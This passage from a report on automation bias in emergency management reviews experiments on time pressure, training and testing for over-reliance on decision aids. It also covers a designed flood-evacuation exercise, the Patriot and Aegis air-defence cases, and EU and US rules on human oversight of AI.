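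In the main experiment, the researchers assigned 316 people to work with or without time pressure. The time-pressure group had two timers, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other groups but over-relied on it more. This pattern did not appear without time pressure.

Deciding first may therefore be most useful when people are rushed, although that is also when they have the least time to do it. The result comes from untrained volunteers solving puzzles, and the timers could not reproduce the fear and noise of an emergency. Both ways of presenting the advice included an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help under pressure.

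The papers above on confidence scores do not report using a countdown in their experiments. A score is quick to read, which makes it attractive for urgent decisions, but hurried users might follow a high score without looking at anything else.

In a smaller experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same when the timers were off. If emergency staff respond similarly, a manager may keep making hurried decisions after a busy spell ends.

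### One evacuation, step by step

An agency could combine the three designs on one screen. Here is how the decision about Millside and Ferry Lane might go if the county had linked its gauges and emergency calls to that screen. The times are guesses. For comparison, in the experiment by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, people naming plants and animals spent an average of 16 seconds on a first answer and another 10 after seeing the AI's suggestions.

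| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. See the evidence | The screen shows gauges, recent calls and the age of each data source, but no forecast. The manager notices the rising gauge and the call at Ferry Lane | 40 |
| 2. Decide first | The manager marks Ferry Lane as in danger and Millside as probably safe | 20 |
| 3. See the advice | The tool recommends evacuating Millside. Beside it is the tool's record: right in 8 of 10 similar floods, none since the embankment was built | 10 |
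| 4. See the explanation | A map shows the predicted water crossing the new embankment, with the crossing marked in red | 20 |
| 5. Check the disagreement | The manager rings the resident at Ferry Lane and a road crew near Millside | 90 |
| 6. Decide | The manager orders the evacuation of Ferry Lane and asks the crew to keep watching Millside | 10 |

The sequence takes 190 seconds. Accepting or rejecting a single recommendation might take 15 seconds, so the screen adds almost three minutes. The telephone calls take up nearly half of the 190 seconds, and the manager makes them only because the first answer and the advice disagree. If they agreed, the decision would take less than two minutes, but the manager would not check whether both were wrong.

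The experiments tested parts of this sequence together, such as deciding first with confidence labels, but none tested all of it. The second step is the weakest. Suppose there were no embankment and the tool was right about Millside, where the gauge was still low because the water was several hours upstream. The manager would have marked Millside as safe and would then have to reverse a recorded judgment. Managers might find it easier to revise their judgment if they used the screen to record which districts to check first instead of which were safe. The agency could also require a check before anyone dismisses a warning.

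The sequence's three minutes matter little if the flood is six hours away. With only twenty minutes, they would use up about a sixth of the time available, so the manager might order both evacuations immediately and make the calls while people are leaving. A dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest can't wait three minutes. At most, that screen could reasonably require a single key press to record the dispatcher's own judgment before the alert appears, and even that would need testing on simulated calls to make sure it did not delay the ambulance.

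## What kind of training reduces over-reliance?

The best-supported training lets people experience a machine's mistakes before they rely on it. But most of the evidence comes from engineering students, and practice with one kind of error did not protect them from the other. Warnings about automation bias are less effective, and the effect of general knowledge about AI is uncertain. In one study, fire commanders learned in an hour to plan more explicitly before acting, but the study involved no machine advice.

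An agency could train the emergency manager who evacuated Millside in four ways.

| Kind of training | What the emergency manager would do |
|---|---|
| Warning about the bias | Learn that people tend to follow wrong advice and to read silence as an all-clear |
| Teaching how the tool works and fails | Learn that the tool relies on a terrain map, which can be out of date |
| Meeting the tool's errors | Manage a practice flood in which the tool picks the wrong district |
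| Practising command decisions | Practise stating a goal, an expected result and the risks before giving an order |

### Warnings

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Later experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, but some training has made the errors less common. For example, explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

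Warnings take almost no effort to give, so an agency may as well give them. In the experiments below, every student, including those in the comparison groups, heard that the machine could fail. Any benefit from seeing it fail therefore adds to the benefit of a warning.

### Meeting the machine's errors

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated space-capsule life-support system described earlier. An aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, half the students saw the aid detect all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute block which faults they had failed to notice.

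All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before missing one, missed another soon afterwards, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis. The results cover 23 students, because one did not follow the instructions.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
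| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the other students had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first miss. Emergency staff without training may also learn from a tool's first serious failure, but they would do so during a real emergency, such as a flood.

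The training had no effect on commission errors. About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with similar proportions in both groups, even though the aid had just missed two faults. Bahner and colleagues concluded that the students judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately. This is reasonable, since a tool can be good at one job and poor at another, but it means that trainers have to demonstrate both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

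An earlier experiment by Bahner, Manzey and a colleague, also with 24 participants, had shown the reverse. Trainees who experienced wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that the aid might fail, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of the participants, about five people, went on to make a commission error by following a wrong diagnosis. They had generally checked less than the others, so it's reasonable to expect that training that increases checking will also reduce commission errors, though five errors are too few to establish that it did.

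The experiment with 88 students, covered earlier, is stronger evidence on this point, because students who had seen one early failure made far fewer commission errors later. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper on the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report that these students also checked more thoroughly without taking significantly longer to decide. Better checking might therefore add little time when the evidence is only a click away.

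These experiments didn't test whether encountering errors in training makes people reject good advice. Bahner and colleagues measured checking, omission errors and commission errors, but not how often students overruled a correct diagnosis. They also tested the students within hours of training, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

### Teaching people about AI

Physicians in Qazi's first trial were misled by a language model despite twenty hours of AI training. A survey experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI might even increase reliance on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

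Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They argue that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding of it, and people with more knowledge recognise its limits.

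If that is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could turn sceptical staff into overconfident ones. However, the estimates combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more errors, ignored more good advice, or both. Few respondents scored near the top of the knowledge scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 got both knowledge questions fully right, and half scored below 0.2 on an index that ran up to 0.86. The study also did not teach anyone about AI, so people with more background in it may have differed in other ways.

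An emergency manager could also explain machine learning without knowing that the county's flood tool uses a terrain map made before the embankment was built. Teaching staff about such weaknesses in their own tools seems more useful than teaching them about AI in general, although these studies didn't test this.

### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the 9,000-person study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets learn about AI as part of their education, and all of them do military training.

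Each person first practised identifying five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, and on most of these they received advice that was randomly right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues measured errors only when the AI gave advice on one of the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
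|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first pair of error rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, makes over-reliance look about half as common as the adjusted pair does, mainly because the denominators differ. The lower rates divide the errors by all the counted trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make a commission error. The adjusted estimates use only trials with wrong advice, and also account for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it.

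Since the advice was wrong about half the time, a rough calculation gives nearly the same result without any adjustment:

20 / (516 ÷ 2) ≈ 7.8 per cent for the cadets

143 / (1,592 ÷ 2) ≈ 18.0 per cent for the public

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The larger percentages are the relevant ones for an agency that wants to know how its staff behave when a tool fails.

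The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. They imply that the cadets rejected it in 229 of the roughly 258 trials with right advice, or 89 per cent. With only two possible answers, people can reject right advice only if their own first answer was wrong, and cadets who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly are very unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that the cadets resisted bad advice better than the public but rejected just as much good advice.

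The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who already had the right answer and kept it seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, but the problem appears to be larger than that. Measuring under-reliance would mean counting only the trials in which the first answer was wrong. Until someone does that, the similar figures of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

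The study also isn't a trial of training, because it had no comparison group of similar untrained cadets and didn't test the same cadets before their training. Admission to West Point is selective, and of the 529 cadets the course director emailed, 236 volunteered and received a small bonus in course marks. They did the task in 2025, and the public sample did it in 2022. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

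Skill may account for a small part of the difference. The public did hardly better than chance in practice, so many of them had good reason to think a machine would be more accurate, while the cadets had more reason to keep their own answers. In the 9,000-person study, however, each extra practice aircraft identified correctly was associated with only about one percentage point less switching after AI advice. The cadets correctly identified a little over one more practice aircraft out of five than the public did, which on that estimate would explain little of the gap.

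AI background did not clearly predict who followed wrong advice either, once Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the other differences. This weakens the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their military training, motivation or West Point's selection process could each be responsible.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. Across human and AI advice, they switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying more on well-tested advisers is generally sensible, but the cadets gained nothing from it in this experiment because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever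 the description. During a flood, an emergency manager would need to know whether a vendor's "extensive testing" had included similar floods.

### Practising command decisions

In principle, practice in making decisions could help people question advice from any source. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes* (2015), tested a short course for British fire commanders, who often assess a situation and then act without visibly planning first. The course taught commanders to ask themselves, before carrying out a decision, why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

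In training that took about an hour, commanders watched clips of a water rescue and explained what they would do next, using either the three questions or standard practice. Within an hour of finishing, 46 of them commanded a house fire, a road collision and a skip fire in virtual reality. Those with standard training usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, while those who had learned the questions more often made a plan first. The group that had learned the questions also anticipated how the incident might develop about 12 times on average, compared with 5 times in the other group, and responded just as quickly to unexpected events, such as a sudden rise in temperature.

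Cohen-Hatton and Honey repeated the scenarios with ten commanders and real crews on a training ground, then recreated the house fire by burning a building. The trained commanders again planned more explicitly. On the training ground, though, the difference in anticipation could have been due to chance.

It is less clear that the commanders thought differently. The course had them practise explaining their decisions aloud, and the researchers judged planning largely from what commanders said and did, so some of those with standard training may have had plans they kept to themselves. The comparison group might also have made equally good decisions, since the researchers did not score whether each plan was right. The trained commanders took up the first two of the three questions most clearly. They mentioned risks and benefits only slightly more often than the comparison group, and that difference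 could have been due to chance.

Nobody in these scenarios received machine advice, so the study can't show whether the questions reduce automation bias. They might help by getting managers to state their assumptions aloud. If the emergency manager said, "I expect water to reach Millside by four," a colleague with the gauge readings could object. But a manager could also answer all three questions by reading from the flood tool, and the order would sound well reasoned even though nobody had checked it. A trainer could guard against this by asking for at least one reason that does not come from the tool.

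Commanders also differ in how readily they accept information of any kind. Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, studied 19 fire commanders during two simulated incidents a year apart, in which a poor rating could reduce their pay and status. Some accepted too little information and tended to miss things, while others accepted too much and tended to believe false information. These tendencies were moderately consistent from one year to the next.

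If the same tendencies affect how commanders treat machine advice, the same training will not suit everyone. Telling a whole team to be more sceptical might help those who believe too much, but make the others more likely to dismiss a correct flood warning. Sallis and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well commanders understood the situation and how well they thought they understood it. Commanders therefore cannot be expected to know which correction they need, and a trainer would have to show them their errors.

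Training also has to suit how officers decide under pressure. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, argue that experienced responders usually recognise a familiar pattern and consider the first plausible action, with little time to compare alternatives. This works less well when the hazard is unfamiliar or the signs are misleading. Relying on familiar patterns is also a reason to practise with a tool's errors, because officers might learn to recognise a typical failure, such as a forecast that ignores recent building work, as quickly as they recognise dangerous smoke.

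### An exercise for an operations centre

The exercise below combines these methods in a two-hour simulated flood with 20 decisions. The tool is right on 16, recommends the wrong action on two, and fails to flag a danger on two. These four mistakes are seeded errors, meaning the trainer put them in deliberately. They are there to teach, though seeded errors can also be used for measurement. "Tested" in the table means that an experiment compared people who had this element with people who did not.

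| Element | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without the tool | Staff first judge two districts from gauges and calls alone | Inferred: all the Berlin students learned to work without the aid, so there was no comparison |
| A run of right advice | The tool is right on the first eight decisions, including some where no action is needed | Inferred: experimenters used such runs to study errors, not to teach |
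| A wrong recommendation | The tool recommends evacuating Millside, but a road crew reports dry streets | Tested on students: they checked later recommendations more |
| A missed danger | The tool shows no warning for Ferry Lane, but the gauge is rising and a resident calls | Tested on students: they made fewer omission errors at the next missed alarm |
| A surprising but correct warning | The tool recommends evacuating a dry district because the water is still upstream | Inferred: it should discourage staff from rejecting everything that looks odd |
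| Three questions | Before each order, the manager states the goal, the expected result and the risks | Tested on fire commanders: they planned more explicitly. The effect on over-reliance is inferred |
| Debrief | Staff learn which errors they missed, compare their memory with the screen log and discuss why the tool failed | Inferred: the Berlin students had feedback, but only together with the missed alarms |
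| Repetition | Staff meet new errors in other districts at a later session | Inferred: the experiments followed people for hours, not months |

The trainer should tell staff beforehand that the tool may be wrong, as the Berlin researchers did, but not when it will be. The errors also need to vary, because staff who learn only that the tool misjudges Millside will check only Millside next time. In the debrief, the trainer can point out that the same fault could affect any district where someone has built an embankment, raised a road or moved a channel since the map was made.

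Four errors in 20 decisions may be far more than staff would see from a good tool in ordinary use. By the reasoning applied earlier to the mammography readers, someone who knew nothing else about the tool would leave the exercise expecting it to be right with probability

(16 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 77 per cent

An exercise that packs many rare failures into one afternoon can make a tool seem less reliable than it is. If the tool is actually right 95 per cent of the time, that impression could lead staff to overrule good warnings. The trainer should tell staff the tool's real record and explain why the exercise contains so many failures. Including surprising but correct warnings in the exercise also helps prevent staff from dismissing good advice. The debrief should give as much attention to good advice that staff rejected as to bad advice that they followed.

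Software for such exercises is already in development. In *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform*, Dai and Gottron describe a game that an AI institute at Carnegie Mellon University is building with the American Red Cross. Players distribute shelter, food and specialist staff as a flood spreads, while AI agents make suggestions. The game records each decision, and researchers can alter the suggestions to see how people respond. Dai and Gottron report no results, but a game like this could test the inferred elements on people who work in emergency management. Kern and colleagues are using virtual-reality simulations with eye-tracking to study how officers make decisions, and the eye-tracking could also show whether a commander looked at the evidence against a recommendation.

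An agency can begin without special software by printing false forecasts, or by running a separate copy of the tool so that no practice order reaches the public. Finding someone to plant the errors is harder, because an emergency manager who works alone cannot be surprised by mistakes he or she wrote. Two neighbouring counties could prepare exercises for each other. Each exercise should include everyone who might be on duty when the tool fails, because the protection seen in the experiments came from experiencing an error firsthand.

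## How can an agency test for over-reliance, and what must it do by law?

To find out whether its staff over-rely on a tool, an agency has to test the people and the tool together, including on cases where the tool is wrong or gives no output. A small exercise can expose a serious problem but can't detect a modest improvement from a new screen design. From December 2027, European Union law will require human oversight of software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches crews, but it doesn't specify how well the overseers must perform.

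### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A vendor's accuracy figure measures the software alone. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who used it, so its score was a poor guide to theirs. A larger study, by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, shows that a tool can also make people perform much worse than they would without it.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Participants worked with no AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and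 low ratings to the others.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones. The researchers recommend testing mediocre predictions too, but their article gives figures only for the two extremes.

A fall of more than 100 per cent makes sense if the score measures the gap between the two kinds of patient. Suppose an unaided nurse's level of concern is 7 for an emergency patient and 4 for a stable one, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points, a 100 per cent fall closes it, and a 120 per cent fall leaves the nurse slightly more worried about the stable patient.

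Participants who saw the algorithm's misleading predictions got some cases wrong that participants without AI handled easily. Testing people and the algorithm separately would not have predicted this, and might have suggested that each would cover the other's weaknesses. The highlighted data did little to help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away".

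An average score can hide the problem. If a tool improves performance by 60 per cent on nine cases in ten and reduces it by 110 per cent on the tenth, the average change is

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = +43 per cent

An agency that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool without learning what happens in the tenth case.

Most of the participants were undergraduates reading charts, so the percentages may not apply to experienced nurses at a bedside, let alone to dispatchers. Morey, Rayo and Woods also have an interest in the result, since they developed the method they recommend, which tests people and software together. But the method does not depend on these particular percentages. They acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, which is an obstacle for a county with one emergency manager.

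### A test before purchase

*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes several ways for health organisations to examine a product before they commit to it, including vendor demonstrations, scenarios written by the buyer, usability tests and trial deployments. Vendor demonstrations are the least useful of these for measuring over-reliance, because the vendor has no reason to show the tool failing.

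A county considering the flood tool could write its own scenarios from past storms in districts where it knows what happened. It would need four kinds of case.

| What happened | What the tool shows | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| The district flooded | A recommendation to evacuate | Staff reject it (under-reliance) |
| The district stayed dry | A seeded recommendation to evacuate | Staff follow it (commission error) |
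| The district flooded | No warning, a seeded failure | Staff do nothing (omission error) |
| The district stayed dry | No warning | Staff evacuate anyway (under-reliance, if silence counts as advice) |

One group would handle half the cases with the tool and the other half without it, and a second group would do the reverse. The county would then have aided and unaided decisions on every case, and nobody would see the same case twice. Staff without the tool should still have the gauges and call log on screen. Otherwise the test would measure the value of having the data in one place, which the pilots choosing an airport near Hamburg appreciated even without AI.

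The county needs the unaided decisions to interpret the cases where the tool stays silent. If staff miss 9 floods in 20 with the tool, the county can't attribute those misses to the tool until it knows how many they miss without it. They might miss 8 without it because the gauges are hard to read.

Staff should also face their usual interruptions and deadlines during the test. Most of the tool's advice should be right, because people who see an error every few minutes will start looking for errors. The test should record whether each decision is correct and how long it takes.

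### What 20 decisions can show

Suppose staff accept 6 of 20 seeded wrong recommendations, a rate of 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 54 per cent, so the result is reasonably compatible with any true rate in that range. If the true rate were 12 per cent, staff would accept six or more in only about one test in 40. If it were 54 per cent, they would accept six or fewer about as rarely.

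The county then redesigns the screen and repeats the exercise with new cases. Staff accept 3 of 20, half the earlier rate. But if the two screens were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45 per cent of the time, so one exercise with each screen can't show that the new one helped.

A rule of thumb gives the number of decisions needed with each screen for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference:

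n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. For a fall from 30 to 15 per cent, p is 0.225 and d is 0.15, so n is about 124. The county would need about 250 seeded errors in all. Few agencies could manage that alone, but several using the same tool could run the same scenarios and pool the results.

Even 20 decisions may contain less information than they seem to, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If five people make four decisions each, the equivalent number of independent decisions is

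20 / (1 + 3ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 20 decisions are worth about 10 or 11. It is better to test ten people on two errors each than five people on four.

A small test can reveal a large problem. If staff accept 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, the confidence interval for their true error rate runs from 68 to 99 per cent, which is reason enough to delay the purchase. A perfect score is less conclusive, because staff who reject all 20 could still have a true error rate of up to 17 per cent.

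### Testing a tool in service

Agencies should plant false recommendations only in drills, never in real emergencies. To compare live decisions with and without advice, an agency could hide the advice at random, as the Copenhagen researchers did with half of their alerts. This is defensible only while there is real doubt about whether the advice helps. A milder method is to have staff record their own judgment before seeing the advice in a random sample of non-urgent decisions. The agency can then see how often staff switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

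To find omission errors, the agency has to start from actual emergencies, because a list of the tool's warnings leaves out the dangers it missed. Each month, the agency could list the confirmed floods or cardiac arrests, then check whether the tool flagged each one and what staff did.

*NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for the use of AI in nursing, suggests tracking the share of AI recommendations that staff independently verify and the number of AI-related near misses they report each quarter. Both measures take little effort to collect but are easy to misread. Staff can tick a box marked "verified" without taking in the evidence, a problem also seen in the life-support experiment. A rise in near-miss reports might mean that the tool is getting worse or that staff have become more willing to report problems.

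The easiest figure to collect is how often staff agree with the tool, but by itself it is a weak measure of over-reliance. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. One manager accepts the 90 right recommendations and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another can't tell them apart and accepts 90 per cent of each kind, or 81 right and 9 wrong. Both agree with the tool 90 per cent of the time, but the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes 82.

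Staff may follow the tool only because their supervisor expects it or because overruling it means filling in a form, so a high agreement rate does not show that they trust it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have run similar air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, under very different rules. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. CSET compares them to show how an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely.

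The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics described the training as "rote drills". Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misidentified two coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person who could have refused the mistaken engagement confirmed it.

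The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one.

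The comparison suggests that the rules mattered, but it can't show how much, because the two services defend against different threats and each case rests on a few accidents. The Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't establish what that crew had learned. It's also unclear whether the crew distrusted Aegis, since they may have misread its display under stress. Still, the Patriot deaths are a warning to any agency that relies on an "approve" button as a safeguard.

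### What an agency controls

An emergency agency should choose its tools' default settings deliberately instead of keeping the vendor's. If a flood tool sends evacuation orders unless someone stops them, a distracted manager evacuates a town by doing nothing. If the tool waits for approval, the same distraction delays the order, which is worse when the warning is right. The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm.

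The agency also decides who may overrule the tool. At two in the morning, a duty officer who needs the director's permission to reject a recommendation may accept it rather than call. Letting the officer reject recommendations alone avoids that problem but makes it easier to dismiss a correct flood warning. A sensible compromise would let the duty officer order extra precautions alone, such as warning residents of Ferry Lane, but require a second opinion before cancelling a warning.

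An agency could ask operators for one line of evidence both when they accept the software's advice and when they overrule it, or for a tick or spoken note when time is short. This would be fairer than asking for a written reason only when they overrule it, as many organisations would naturally do. That practice makes agreeing easier and leaves no record of why people accepted bad advice. The log should also keep what the tool showed when the operator decided, since its map may have changed by the time of the review.

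If reviewers blame officers based only on the outcome, agreeing with the tool can be safer for officers than overruling it. When an officer overrules a warning that later proves correct because two gauges and a road crew contradicted it, reviewers should judge the decision by that evidence.

In a survey of emergency nurses, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, those who felt safe to speak up had more favourable attitudes towards AI-assisted triage. This gives limited support to the idea that blame matters. The survey measured attitudes and intentions at one time, so it doesn't show that these nurses are better at catching the software's errors.

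### European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, names automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces.

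The article's description of automation bias fits commission errors better than omission errors, though overseers must also be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. It does not mention the opposite danger, rejecting correct advice. Awareness of the bias is a modest goal, since explaining it to Skitka's students had no effect on their omission errors.

The EU AI Act treats certain AI systems used in emergency response as high-risk. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) explains that Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples of which uses fall within these categories and which do not.

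| Draft classification | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency; software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency; a wildfire tool that clearly recommends where to send crews |
| Outside the emergency-services category | Call transcription that doesn't rate the call; flood or wildfire forecasts with no link to dispatch; training simulations |
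| Within the category but exempt | Weather analysis used to position crews in advance, if analysts and the commander confirm it; a display of casualties and sensor readings for a commander at the scene |

The European Commission invited comments on its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026, so the examples may change before formal adoption.

Under the draft, the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert would be high-risk. The Millside flood tool is harder to classify because none of the draft's examples is a tool that recommends evacuating residents. If regulators treated it as a forecast with no link to dispatch, it would fall outside this category, even though people could drown if it were wrong.

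The exemptions also depend on the assumption that human checks work. Regulators would exempt the weather analysis partly because analysts and a commander confirm it. The commander's display would be exempt because it only organises facts, but facts alone can mislead, as the accurate drone video did in the petrochemical exercise.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, agencies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may not show whether a manager looked at a river gauge on another website, and six months is too short to compare one flood season with the next. EENA adds that public bodies must assess a system's likely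 effects on fundamental rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including emergency dispatch, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments also softened the Act's general training duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

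The delay was partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agency therefore has no official test of whether its oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it will be difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias.

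### American rules

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI for local emergency agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework calls for human oversight, but it is voluntary. In April 2025, White House memorandum M-25-21 directed federal agencies, including FEMA, to test high-impact AI before using it and to train its operators. The memorandum does not bind counties or cities, whose duties depend on state law, grant conditions, and their own contracts and policies.

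### Does a required overseer help?

Critics of human-oversight rules argue that they can make a system look safer without making it safer. An overseer who approves nearly everything isn't checking the software, but may still be blamed for its mistakes. Knowing that a person will review the output could also make an agency less careful about which tool it buys. The Ohio State results support this criticism, because misleading predictions made the nurses, who were supposed to be the safeguard, worse at their own job.

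Overseers can do harm in the other direction too, by rejecting right advice, as some dispatchers did in Copenhagen.

The law requires human overseers to have training, authority and an understanding of the system's limits, not just to be present. The Patriot crews arguably lacked some of these. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise holds that how an organisation implements oversight affects whether it works. People can also know about things the software doesn't account for, such as an embankment the county has built. If the emergency manager had had no part in the decision, there would have been nobody to answer the resident of Ferry Lane.

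This reply justifies giving people the means to oversee a tool, but an agency still has to show that they use them. It can do so by measuring how often staff fail to catch the tool's errors. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time and staff accept 30 per cent of its errors, then 1.5 per cent of its recommendations will lead staff into a mistake. If the 30 per cent comes from a test with only 20 seeded errors, the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7 per cent of recommendations. This range excludes correct recommendations that staff reject. If 2.7 per cent would be unacceptable, the agency needs a better tool, an independent source of evidence or a larger test before it relies on staff to catch errors.
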